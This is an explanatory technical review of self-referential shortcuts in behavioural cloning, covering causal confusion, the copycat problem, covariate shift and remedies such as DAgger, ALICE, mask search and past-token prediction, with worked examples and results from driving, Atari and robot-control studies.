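# Self-referential shortcuts: learned policies that act on their own body, past actions or earlier text instead of the task

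## What it means for a policy to act on its own state

A self-referential shortcut is a fault of learned control systems, from self-driving cars to language models. The system picks its next action based on facts about itself (its speed, the position of its gripper, its last action, its own earlier text) instead of the situation in front of it. The fault arises because these facts are correlated with the situation in the training data. A driver who is moving usually keeps moving, so a car's speed predicts the driver's next action well. A network trained to predict drivers' actions can therefore rely on the speed and make little use of the road. Its predictions look excellent on recorded drives, but once the network is driving, the speed results from its own earlier choices, including the bad ones.

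### Policies and recordings

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. The policies in this report are learned and are usually neural networks. A network that turns camera images into steering commands is a policy, and so is a language model, which maps the text so far to the next word.

A common way to train a policy from examples is behavioural cloning. An expert, often a human driver or a person steering a robot arm by remote control, does the task many times while a computer records the sensor readings and the expert's actions. The network then learns to predict the expert's action from those readings. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, choose the network's parameters θ to maximise the sum of log π_θ(a | o) over all recorded pairs of an observation o and an expert action a. Here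 π_θ(a | o) is the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's action. The sum measures only agreement with the expert, not whether the policy completes the task. Large-scale robot control today relies mainly on behavioural cloning, according to Park and Levine (2026) in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. The first stage of training a language model, predicting the next word of human text, has the same form.

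Engineers can judge a cloned policy by its held-out error or by rollouts. Held-out error measures how badly the policy predicts the expert's actions in recordings set aside before training. In a rollout, the policy acts and has to deal with the consequences of its own actions. Held-out error takes only a little computing time to measure, while a rollout on a real robot takes minutes of attention and a reset by hand, as Cowling (2026) points out in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*. This makes it tempting to use held-out error as a substitute for rollouts.

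### Own state and task state

We can write the policy's input as a pair, (s, w). Own state, s, is anything in the input that describes the policy's own body or that the policy itself produced. Task state, w, is everything else, such as the road, the object on the table or the user's question. The split depends on what the information is about, so one input channel can carry both. For example, a single camera image may show both the car's dashboard (s) and a pedestrian (w).

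In the literature, a policy's own state can be its body, its past actions or its own text. Body covers a vehicle's speed and a robot's proprioception, meaning its measurements of its own joints, gripper position and gripper opening. Past actions may be given to the policy as an explicit input, or the network may recover them from the last few camera frames. Own text is what a language model has already written, which is part of its input alongside the user's words. A network can use or misuse any of this information, such as a speed reading, without situational awareness, that is, without knowing what it is or what circumstances it is in.

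Most use of own state is sound, so evidence that a policy depends on its own state is not enough to show a fault. An arm needs some way of telling where its gripper is to reach for a cup, and a car's braking distance depends on its speed. Proprioception gives a robot compact and accurate information about its own configuration, as Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, although they argue for removing it. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) gives threading as an example of a task in which proprioception makes the movement more precise and robust. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, call dependence on past actions "often essential", because a controller that ignores what it just did may switch back and forth between two options. Similarly,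 a writer who has named a character Anna on page one needs that earlier text to keep the name consistent.

### A test for the shortcut

A self-referential shortcut can be identified only by comparing the policy's action with the right action. Let a*(s, w) be the action the task calls for when the policy's own state is s and the task state is w. Suppose we change s to s′ while keeping w fixed, and the right action stays the same, so that a*(s′, w) = a*(s, w). If the policy's action changes anyway, because s was correlated with the expert's action in training, the policy has a self-referential shortcut. Setting one variable directly while holding the others fixed is called an intervention.

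A policy could pass that test by ignoring its own state altogether, so *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of edit to score vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that build on a pretrained vision-language model and turn images and an instruction into movements. The first kind should leave the action unchanged. For the arm's own motion, this edit substitutes a different approach to the same pose. The second kind should change the action by a known amount. The edited input shows a gripper that has closed on nothing, and the arm should reopen the gripper instead of lifting. Let R be the policy's average response to the first kind of edit, relative to the size of a normal action, and let S be the share of the required change that the policy makes in response to the second kind, both clipped between 0 and 1. The score is 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R), which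 is high only if R is low and S is high. A policy that ignores the input has R = 0 and S = 0, so it scores zero.

Changing a policy's own state can mean moving its arm or falsifying the arm's sensor readings, and these are different interventions. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark that alters a simulated robot's hardware set-up, falsified the readings by adding up to 5 cm of position noise and 8 degrees of orientation noise to the proprioceptive data. At the first step of each run the camera images were identical to those of the unaltered run, so any change in the first action came from the false readings alone. The first action of a model named π0.5 moved by 0.019, no more than its ordinary random variation. That of another model, X-VLA, moved by 0.436, and its success rate fell by 0.199. But X-VLA outputs absolute hand positions and has to work from where its hand is, so a false reading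 should affect it. The success rates of two other models, NORA and MolmoAct, did not fall, because their software never passes the readings to the network. Corrupting a sensor therefore measures how much a policy depends on it, but judging whether that dependence is a fault also requires working out what the right action would have been, given what the policy could know.

### Seeing the brake light and setting it

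de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the fault with a thought experiment. Two networks of the same design learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both models reach low training error, yet on the road model B drives well and model A does not, because model A has learned to brake only when the brake light is on. It treats an effect of braking as the reason for braking.

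A made-up example shows why a policy might learn this shortcut. Suppose the recorded driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames out of every 200, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The light is on in 20 frames, and the driver is still braking in 19 of them. It is off in the other 180, and the driver starts to brake in only one of them. The rule "brake if the light is on" therefore matches the driver in 198 of 200 frames, or 99%, without using any information about pedestrians.

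The rule doesn't distinguish between seeing a variable and setting it. If A is the expert's action and X is the light, the ordinary conditional probability p(A | X) gives how often the driver brakes in recorded frames where the light is on, which is 95% in the invented example. p(A | do(X)) gives how often the driver would brake if someone reached in and switched the light on. This is 10%, the driver's usual rate, because the driver is watching the road, not the light.

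The do-notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, Pearl (2013) explains that a barometer reading helps predict a storm if one observes it, but not if one has forced it by hand. Formally, each variable is a function of its causes and a random disturbance. Setting a variable replaces its function with a fixed value and leaves every other function unchanged. In the car, setting the light is like cutting the wire between it and the pedal. The light no longer depends on the pedal, but whatever depended on the light still responds to it.

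The brake light is a nuisance correlate, an input that predicts the expert's action in the data but does not cause it. Causal confusion, also called causal misidentification, occurs when a cloned policy treats such a correlate as a cause. de Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner whose p(A | do(X)) matches the expert's everywhere must have the right causal graph, meaning the right list of which inputs influence the action. Matching p(A | X) on the recordings does not guarantee this. This also explains why model A does worse with more information. Giving a real-world policy its past observations can likewise hurt its performance, even though they only add information, which Park and Levine count among the puzzles of behavioural cloning.

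Researchers disagree about whether "causal" is the right word for these failures. Spencer and colleagues attribute them to covariate shift, a difference between the inputs in training and those in use. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes them as an unsolved hazard of imitation learning under either name.

### The feedback loop

When the 99% accurate rule controls the car, it starts with the brake light off, so it does not brake, the light stays off, and the car never brakes. If a stray error makes the rule brake once, the light comes on and the rule keeps braking indefinitely. On the recordings, the rule was wrong in only two of 200 frames, but those were the only two that required a decision, because they were when the driver started and stopped braking.

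In a recording, own state results from the expert's choices, which were mostly good, so it carries information about what the expert saw. If the brake light is on, there was probably something to brake for. But in a rollout the policy's choices produce the state, which then carries information about the policy's mistakes. Spencer and colleagues describe two ways an action can get back into the input. It can do so through the world, as when braking lowers the speed that the policy reads a moment later, or directly, when the engineer includes the last action in the input.

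During a rollout, a policy's predictions affect which inputs come next, whereas standard learning theory assumes they do not. This feedback can greatly increase the number of errors. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert's own actions lead to, and a run lasts T steps. If errors had no after-effects, the policy would make about Tε of them on average. But an early error can take it into situations the expert never recorded, where it may keep making errors until the run ends. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case as T²ε.

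Another cited example involves sequence prediction without a robot. A predictor learns to produce the next item from the correct previous item, and errs with probability ε. At test time it receives its own previous output instead. The expected number of mistakes over T steps is then T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε + 1/2. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is about 29 mistakes, compared with one at the training error rate.

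Language models are trained on correct preceding text but then run on their own output, so they are open to the same loop. They can also make a subtler error. When a human author names a street in a letter, the author probably knew the street, so a model trained on such letters does well to treat the name as a fact when it predicts what follows. If the model made up the name itself, the name isn't evidence of anything, but the input looks the same. This error, in which a sequence model treats its own actions as evidence about something hidden, is called *causal delusion*. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) traces the idea to work by Ortega and others in 2021.

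### Why held-out error misses it

Held-out recordings come from the same expert as the training recordings, so the brake light accompanies braking just as consistently in them, and a policy that relies on the light scores well. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains that open-loop driving tests score a policy on situations the expert's actions led to, whereas closed-loop tests use situations that result from the policy's own actions.

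A policy can have low held-out error and still fail at its task. Cowling tested four kinds of policy on one small robot arm, with 930 rollouts of a task in which the arm picks up a ball and drops it in a basket. The policy type with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts, and in 96% of its rollouts the arm never left its rest pose. Held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure, because the arm moved in every one. The demonstrations also began with a stretch in which the arm sat idle, and in those frames a policy that stays still is correct. When Cowling cut the idle stretch from the training data, matched policies went from 2 successes in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, while their held-out scores looked slightly worse.

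This suggests a self-referential shortcut, in which the policies take being at rest as a cue to stay at rest, but it does not meet the defining test because Cowling did not alter the joint readings on their own. The room was also dimmer than during recording, and in brighter light the same policies started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2 of 50, so part of the stillness was a reaction to the lighting. The comparison of errors is also uneven, because the policy type with the lowest error had to predict only 24 steps ahead, while another had to predict 100.

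Held-out error is still useful. For one of the other policy types, lower held-out error was strongly linked to success among the rollouts in which the arm did start (a rank correlation of −0.81). *WorldToken* (2026) likewise found, across 50 trained policies, that lower error generally went with more success in rollouts. Held-out error measures how well a policy predicts the expert's actions in the expert's situations, and often that is most of what matters. But the recordings pair the view from the rest pose with holding still. Cowling suggests that to catch an arm that never starts, a held-out set would have to pair that view with the demonstrator's first movement.

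## Imitators that are shown the previous action, and the dispute over causal confusion

The brake light example is a thought experiment. To test whether the fault occurs in practice, de Haan and colleagues gave some cloned policies the previous action as an extra input and compared them with policies that did not have it.

### Five tasks with one extra input

The experiments used five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. The other three, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, are Atari video games. The expert in each task was a program trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score.

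For every task they trained two kinds of policy, with identical networks and demonstrations. One kind received the previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small digit on the screen in the Atari games. The other received random noise in place of the number, or the screen without the digit. The previous action was the expert's in the demonstrations and the policy's own in a rollout.

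Both kinds of policy reached near-zero error on held-out recordings. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies without the extra input approached the expert's reward. Those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the digit had lower held-out loss but earned less reward, so choosing between the two by held-out loss would have selected the worse player.

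The effect also appears when the experts are people rather than programs. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes and repeated the comparison. Plain behavioural cloning scored lower in all 15 games when the previous action was shown on the screen. The median loss was about 26%, with losses of 1% in Freeway, 9% in Enduro and 64% in DemonAttack.

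### Why the previous action predicts the next one

de Haan and colleagues explain the result with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Let X be the policy's inputs at one moment, A the expert's action at that moment, and Z the inputs and action one step earlier. Arrows run from Z to every input in X, because the past shapes the present. Only some of the inputs have an arrow to A. In Pong these would include the position of the ball, but not the digit.

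The digit still predicts the expert's action because the past, Z, determines both the digit and where the ball is, and the ball's position determines what the expert does. Z is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes the digit and the action correlate although neither affects the other. When the cloned policy plays, its own choices replace the expert's in Z, which changes how the digit relates to the right action but not how the ball's position relates to it.

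Correlation alone cannot separate the causes of the expert's action from the other inputs. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carries about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action carried 0.654. Selecting the two most informative inputs would therefore keep the previous action and drop a true cause.

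A standard test from causal statistics, which checks whether an input still carries information about the action once Z is known, also fails. All three inputs gave less than 0.03 bits, so by this test none of them is a cause. The simulator computes the car's present state exactly from its past state and action, so the present state adds almost no information once Z is known. De Haan and colleagues conclude that finding the causes requires an intervention.

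### Searching for the right inputs

Their remedy starts with one network that can act on any subset of its inputs X. A mask G has a one or a zero for each input, and the network computes f([X ⊙ G, G]). The product X ⊙ G keeps the inputs marked one and sets the rest to zero. The square brackets mean that the network also receives the mask itself, so it can distinguish a blanked input from one that happens to be zero. During training, the network learns to predict the expert's action under random masks, so each mask gives a different policy.

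MountainCar's three inputs are position, velocity and previous action, so there are 2³ = 8 masks. Suppose the car is at position −0.5 with velocity 0.02 and has just pushed right, coded as 1. Under the mask (1, 1, 0), the network receives (−0.5, 0.02, 0, 1, 1, 0).

The next step is to find the best mask, for example by running the policies and comparing their rewards. The rewards below are invented. The car loses a point for every step, and a reward of −200 means it never got out of the valley.

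| Mask | Inputs the policy can use | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | none | −200 |
| (1, 0, 0) | position | −200 |
| (0, 1, 0) | velocity | −120 |
| (0, 0, 1) | previous action | −200 |
| (1, 1, 0) | position, velocity | −100 |
| (1, 0, 1) | position, previous action | −200 |
| (0, 1, 1) | velocity, previous action | −180 |
| (1, 1, 1) | all three | −170 |

The algorithm fits a linear formula that gives each input a weight. With one run per mask, an input's weight is the average reward of the four masks that include it minus the average of the four that don't. The weights are +7.5 for position, +57.5 for velocity and −32.5 for the previous action. Keeping the inputs with positive weights gives the mask (1, 1, 0), which also has the highest reward in the table.

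The real search samples masks rather than trying every one. It draws a mask with probability proportional to exp(w·G), where w is the current list of weights, so promising masks come up more often. It then runs the policy with that mask for one episode, refits the weights and repeats.

The other search method queries the expert. The algorithm runs a mixture of the policies, finds the situations where the masks disagree most, and asks the expert what to do in them. It then ranks the masks by how well they match the expert's answers. In the driving example, these situations would include an empty road with the brake light on.

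When the search ran the policies, it found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper and closed most of the gap in reward within tens of episodes. In Pong and UpNDown it matched a policy that had never seen the digit, and in Enduro it brought a clear improvement. The random masks alone were not enough. Using the same network with every input switched on helped in MountainCar and Hopper, but much less than the search, and among the Atari games it helped only in UpNDown. Expert queries closed part of the gap in MountainCar and Hopper but did not work in the Atari games, which de Haan and colleagues suspect is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward.

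The number of masks doubles with each added input, so 30 inputs give about a billion. The linear formula keeps the search manageable by scoring each input separately, but it can't represent inputs that help only in combination.

Each input also has to represent one thing. A screen has thousands of pixels, so for the Atari games de Haan and colleagues first trained a second network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat. When they deliberately mixed the three MountainCar inputs, the reward after the search fell from −137 to −145 with policy runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

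They had also planted the nuisance input themselves, in simple tasks. Wen and colleagues raise this objection and add that the search needs access to the environment during training. A later method, which Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, needs neither rewards nor expert queries, only demonstrations from starting states that the researchers set at random. It masks an input unless some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that input and to what the expert does soon afterwards. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never removes an input that the expert uses. They tested it on two small control tasks, CartPole and Reacher.

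### The reply: covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues agree that these policies fail but reject causal confusion as the diagnosis. They attribute the failure to covariate shift, made worse by feedback, and see no separate causal problem.

Spencer and colleagues base part of their argument on the definition of confounding. An input and an action are confounded if seeing the input and setting it lead to different predictions about the action. They say they could find no true confounder in the five tasks, because all the variables are observed. The 2022 survey *Causal Machine Learning* describes the setting in the same way: the learner sees everything the expert sees, and the only thing it doesn't know is which inputs the expert uses.

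On its own, the brake light is misleading, because a lit light predicts braking but switching it on by hand would not make the driver brake. But a policy sees the whole image. When the light is on and the road is empty, the driver does not brake, even if someone set the light by hand. Given the complete input, observing the light and setting it by hand lead to the same prediction for any combination that the recordings contain. So with unlimited data covering every combination, and a network able to represent the expert's rule, cloning would recover that rule.

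Spencer and colleagues therefore blame finite data or a network that cannot represent the expert's rule, which statisticians call misspecification. In the invented recording, only two frames in 200 distinguish "brake if the light is on" from "brake if there is a pedestrian", so a small dataset contains few such frames. If the network is also so bad at spotting pedestrians that it would misjudge 3% of frames, the light rule fits better however long the recording is, because it is wrong in only 1%. Once the policy drives, its braking errors affect the light it relies on.

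### Asking the expert again

The best-known remedy for covariate shift is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. It first trains a policy by ordinary cloning. The policy then runs, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labeled situations to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. This teaches the policy what to do after its own mistakes.

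The guarantee is that a policy with error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself has an extra cost of at most uTε over T steps, compared with cloning's worst case of T²ε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When mistakes are easy to correct, u is small and the guarantee is much better than cloning's. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

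Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, using a linear controller that steered from the image. More laps of expert driving did not improve the cloned controller, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed how to get unstuck.

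The kart controller received only the image, not its speed or past actions. Covariate shift can therefore make a cloned policy fail even when the policy has no explicit record of its own state to use as a shortcut, which makes this the broader of the two problems.

A third test did feed the system its own output. The task was to read handwritten words one letter at a time. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82% of letters right. Giving it the previous letter as well raised this to 83.6%, even though it was trained with the correct previous letter and had to rely on its own guess at test time. Training with DAgger, which included the system's own mistakes, raised accuracy to 85.5%.

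### Three regimes, and what a simulator can repair

Asking an expert for thousands of labels is often impractical, so Spencer and colleagues examine when it is necessary and distinguish three regimes. For example, take T = 100 steps, ε = 0.01 and u = 1.

In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert's rule exactly. More data then drives ε towards zero, and plain cloning is enough.

In the hard regime, the network cannot represent the rule, and the policy can reach situations that the expert never visits. The bound for cloning is T²ε = 100 mistakes, or one at every step. Only further access to the expert can lower this bound to Tε = 1.

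The "Goldilocks" regime lies between these. The network still can't represent the rule, but the expert at least occasionally visits every situation that the policy reaches. If the policy visits each situation at most C times as often as the expert does, the bound for cloning is TCuε, or 5 mistakes if C = 5.

Spencer and colleagues show that in this middle regime a simulator can replace the new expert queries, using a family of methods they call ALICE. The simplest version runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates how often it visits each situation, and gives more weight to the expert's recorded frames from situations that the policy visits more often than the expert did. It then retrains the policy and repeats the process.

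In the invented recording, the light is on over an empty road in one frame out of 200, or 0.5%. If a policy that keeps braking spends 30% of its run in that situation, the frame gets 60 times its normal weight. The recording already includes the driver's decision not to brake there, so nobody has to ask the driver again. With accurate weights, the bound falls back to Tε if u is 1, as it is here.

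If the expert was never in that situation, there is no frame to reweight. Spencer and colleagues also show that when recovering from a mistake takes several steps, ALICE can do as badly as cloning, while DAgger still works. They argue for ALICE mathematically, and their results tables cover only experts and cloned policies.

They attribute this to the standard benchmarks, on which plain cloning already did so well that a better method had almost nothing to improve. With 25 expert runs, cloning scored 500 out of 500 in CartPole and 3,258 in Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554. They suggest that published work showing poor results for cloning, including that of de Haan and colleagues, had trained it badly or used an unsuitable network. They ask for benchmarks on which the network can't copy the expert perfectly but the demonstrations still cover enough situations, and for new methods to be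 compared with carefully tuned cloning and DAgger.

In their own MountainCar runs, the average reward was −105.4 with the previous action as an extra input and −107.8 without it, so the harm that de Haan and colleagues had found did not reappear. With the previous action added, the score fell from 5,349 to 4,451 in Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, and from 3,353 to 2,919 in Ant, a four-legged one, but results varied too much between runs for either drop to be conclusive. They did not repeat the Atari experiments, where the evidence of harm is strongest.

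### What turns on the dispute

The two accounts overlap more than the argument suggests. "Causal confusion" describes which wrong rule the policy has learned, and "covariate shift" describes why that rule stops working once the policy acts. Later work from both groups comes close to agreeing on this. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, who include two of Spencer's co-authors, classify the 2019 experiments as covariate shift. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues list Spencer's paper among those that discuss the 2019 problem "under various names".

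The two accounts lead to different advice about data and networks. If Spencer and colleagues are right, more demonstrations and a more capable network should be enough whenever the recordings cover the situations that matter. On the causal account, it is safer to find and remove the misleading input, since a better network can fit a misleading correlation just as well. The MountainCar results support Spencer and colleagues. The Atari results show that the harm can be large with ordinary networks and over an hour of play per game. Whether enough data would remove it is unknown, because none of these studies enlarged the network and the dataset together until the effect vanished or levelled off.

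Expert queries help, as both accounts predict. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, DAgger overcame the effect of the extra input, but it took hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper, far more than the mask search used. They also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy by comparing its rollouts with the expert's. In Hopper it learned about equally well with and without the previous action. A method that doesn't model causes can therefore avoid the shortcut if it trains on its own rollouts. The causal approach needed less data, however, with the mask search taking tens of episodes and the adversarial method about 1,500.

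Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning can fail even with infinite data when there is a truly hidden confounder, something the expert knows and the policy can't observe. Vuorio and colleagues illustrate this with a game of five levers. The expert knows which lever is the good one and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The good lever pays out 75% of the time, and the others 25% of the time.

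A cloned policy starts with no information about which lever is good, so it pulls one at random. If that lever doesn't pay, the probability that it is the good one should fall from 1/5 to 1/13. But the cloned policy is subject to causal delusion and treats its own pull as evidence, as if the expert had made it. The chosen lever gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and each of the other four gets 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that the policy implicitly assigns to its lever therefore rises from 1/5 to 0.15/0.45, or 1/3.

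In a similar game, Swamy and colleagues found settings in which the cloned policy repeated its first choice for 2,000 steps and was right one time in five, no better than chance. Methods that trained the policy on its own rollouts matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Cloning did better when the expert made more mistakes, because the recordings then covered more of the situations the policy would encounter.

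Choosing the right inputs can remove causal confusion, but it does not prevent ordinary covariate shift. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robots to walk through mazes. One input was a compass reading that depended on the robot's heading and a hidden wind, and the wind changed between training and use. Methods that used every input almost never reached the goal. Cloning without the compass reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, but only 71% in a large one and 31% in an even longer task, because small errors still accumulated. Two new methods that left out the compass and also learned from their own runs averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate across all the tasks, but an older method that did both reached only 13% in the large maze.

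The dispute has not yet produced a general fix. According to Guo and colleagues, each known case has needed either its own fix or DAgger, which requires extra expert labels, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

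## Policies that work out their last action from past observations and repeat it

In their experiments, de Haan and colleagues included the previous action in the policy's input. A policy that instead receives several past camera frames can usually work out its last action from them. Wen and colleagues use the term "copycat problem" for cases where the policy then repeats that action because doing so matched the expert well in training.

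Past frames can supply information missing from the latest one, such as how fast other cars are moving or where an object was before a robot's arm hid it. Yet Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which policies performed best with only the latest frame. Adding earlier frames improved the policies' predictions on held-out recordings but made them worse at the task. Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, because it would make held-out predictions worse.

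### The traffic-light example

Suppose a recording of a car at a traffic light contains 100 actions. The driver brakes while the light is red and switches to the throttle when it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action correctly predicts 98 of the 99 actions after the first, missing only the switch. When this policy controls the car, it starts out braking at the red light and repeats the brake at every step, so the car stays still even after the light turns green.

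Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time, as they are here, and the past actions can be recovered from the observations. If two successive frames show an identical view of the crossing, the car did not move, so the driver was probably braking. A policy that sees only the latest frame could not make that comparison and would have to rely on the colour of the light.

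### Measuring how much a policy repeats itself

Wen and colleagues looked for this repetition in six tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Most involve making a simulated body, such as a two-legged walker, move forward. The experts were programs with full information about the body. The cloned policies received only the joint positions at the current and previous steps, so they had to compare the two to estimate speed.

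The researchers then trained a small separate network to predict each action from the nine actions before it. They did this for both the expert's runs and the cloned policy's rollouts. The action predictability ratio is the error on the expert's actions divided by the error on the policy's. A ratio above 1 means the policy's next action is easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's is. Wen and colleagues use the logarithm of this ratio.

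The policy was more predictable than the expert in all six tasks. In Hopper, the prediction errors were 0.0086 for the expert and 0.00107 for the policy, a ratio of about 8. The ratio was about 3 in HalfCheetah and almost 40 in Humanoid. Visible failures included a walker that fell after keeping its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and some HalfCheetah policies that never started to move.

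Across the tasks, a higher ratio went with a lower reward relative to the expert's. This doesn't show that repetition caused the failures, because a walker that has fallen over and lies still is easy to predict, whatever made it fall. The ratio is also measured without intervening on the policy's own state, so a high value suggests a self-referential shortcut but doesn't prove one.

### Removing only the unshared information

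To keep the policy from repeating its previous action, Wen and colleagues remove from its internal representation only the information about that action that the next action does not share. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove much of what the policy needs to predict the next one, because the two actions are so similar.

The method trains three networks together. An encoder, E, turns the observation history into a list of numbers, e. A decoder, F, predicts the next action, a_t, from e. An adversary, D, predicts the previous action, a_(t−1), from e, and the encoder is trained to make this prediction fail. The adversary is "target-conditioned", meaning it also receives the correct next action. The encoder is trained to maximise the conditional entropy H(a_(t−1) | e, a_t), which is the uncertainty about the previous action that remains given e and the next action.

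At the traffic light, an adversary given the next action, "throttle", will already predict that the previous one was "throttle" too. The encoder can therefore pass on the evidence for "throttle", such as the green light, without improving the adversary's prediction. It is penalized only for revealing more than that, for example that the car was still braking just before the switch.

The encoder and decoder minimise the following quantity, while the adversary maximises it:

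L(F(e), a_t) + λ·K(e) − α·L(D(e, a_t), a_(t−1))

L is a prediction error, and λ and α are weights. K(e) is an information bottleneck, which penalizes the amount of information that e carries and so discourages the encoder from passing on irrelevant details. The average rewards were as follows (higher is better).

| Task | Cloning, one observation | Cloning, two observations | Two observations, adversary and bottleneck | Expert |
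|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

Even without the adversary, the second observation raised the average reward in five of the six tasks, so copying mostly reduced the benefit of history in these tasks rather than making history harmful. The full method also beat the mask search of de Haan and colleagues in all four tasks where the search could run. DAgger with 1,000 expert queries did even better, reaching 2,170 in Walker2d. In Humanoid, DAgger reached only 812 even with 500,000 queries, so copying was probably not the main obstacle there.

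Held-out error was a poor guide to reward. In Hopper, using the adversary without the bottleneck raised held-out error from 0.0009 to 0.0095 but also raised the reward from 293 to 683. With the bottleneck, the reward there was 1,086 when the adversary received the next action (target-conditioning) and 322 when it did not.

The method reduced repetition in every task, but not always to the expert's level. In Hopper, the predictability ratio fell from about 8 to about 4. In Reacher and Walker2d, it fell below 1, so those policies became less predictable than the expert.

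Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet for policies that work from images. A later method from the same group replaces the adversary with a different training target (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022, *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*). One part of the network receives the whole history and learns to predict the change in action, a_t − a_(t−1). A second part receives the current image and a summary from the first, and chooses the action.

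At the traffic light, the change is zero at every step but one. The first part could score well by always predicting "no change", but its summary would then contain no information about whether the car had been braking, so the second part would have to rely on the light. Chuang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in a driving simulator and in three image-based MuJoCo tasks.

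### Diffusion policies with the opposite fault

These studies used regression policies, which output a single best estimate of the expert's action. Many newer robot policies are diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and remove the noise in steps until a plausible sequence of actions remains. This lets them represent several ways of doing a task. They usually output several future actions at once, called a chunk.

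Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured the predictability ratio of regression and diffusion policies on three simulated robot-arm tasks. The ratio was above 1 for the regression policies, as Wen and colleagues had found, but well below 1 for the diffusion policies. The sizes of the ratios can't be compared between the two papers, because they depend on how many past actions the predictor receives. Wen and colleagues gave it nine past actions, while Torne and colleagues report giving it one in their main text and 15 in their appendix.

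Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of their past actions. Their remedy, past-token prediction, is almost the opposite of the adversary because it trains the policy to retain information about what it has done. From the last 16 observations, the policy has to output the 16 actions that go with them as well as the next 16. This needs no new data because the recordings already contain the past actions.

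The policy can also use the same outputs when the robot acts. It generates several candidate sequences, compares the past actions in each with what the robot did, and carries out the closest match. Choosing among five candidates instead of taking the first raised success by about 5% on three difficult tasks.

Averaging their results over six simulated tasks gives these success rates:

| Policy | Little or no history | History | History with past-token prediction |
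|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 49.5% | 16.5% | 80.7% |
| Regression | 31.3% | 64.8% | 67.8% |

Adding history alone made the diffusion policies perform much worse, but adding past-token prediction as well made them perform better than they did without history. On four tasks with real robots, policies with past-token prediction averaged 70% success, against 15% for policies without history. For regression policies, history alone doubled success, and past-token prediction added little on average. A policy can therefore benefit from its history even when it repeats itself more than the expert does.

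A low ratio is not clear evidence that a policy ignores its past, because a diffusion policy draws its actions at random from a range of plausible ones, and this alone makes them harder to predict. But random draws can't fully explain the low ratio, because the policies with past-token prediction also draw at random, and their ratio came close to the expert's.

Policies that generate actions from noise can also learn to repeat their last action. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, used flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion, to train a simulated drone to fly through forests. The policy's inputs included its last velocity command. Its median error on recorded expert flights was about 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 missions.

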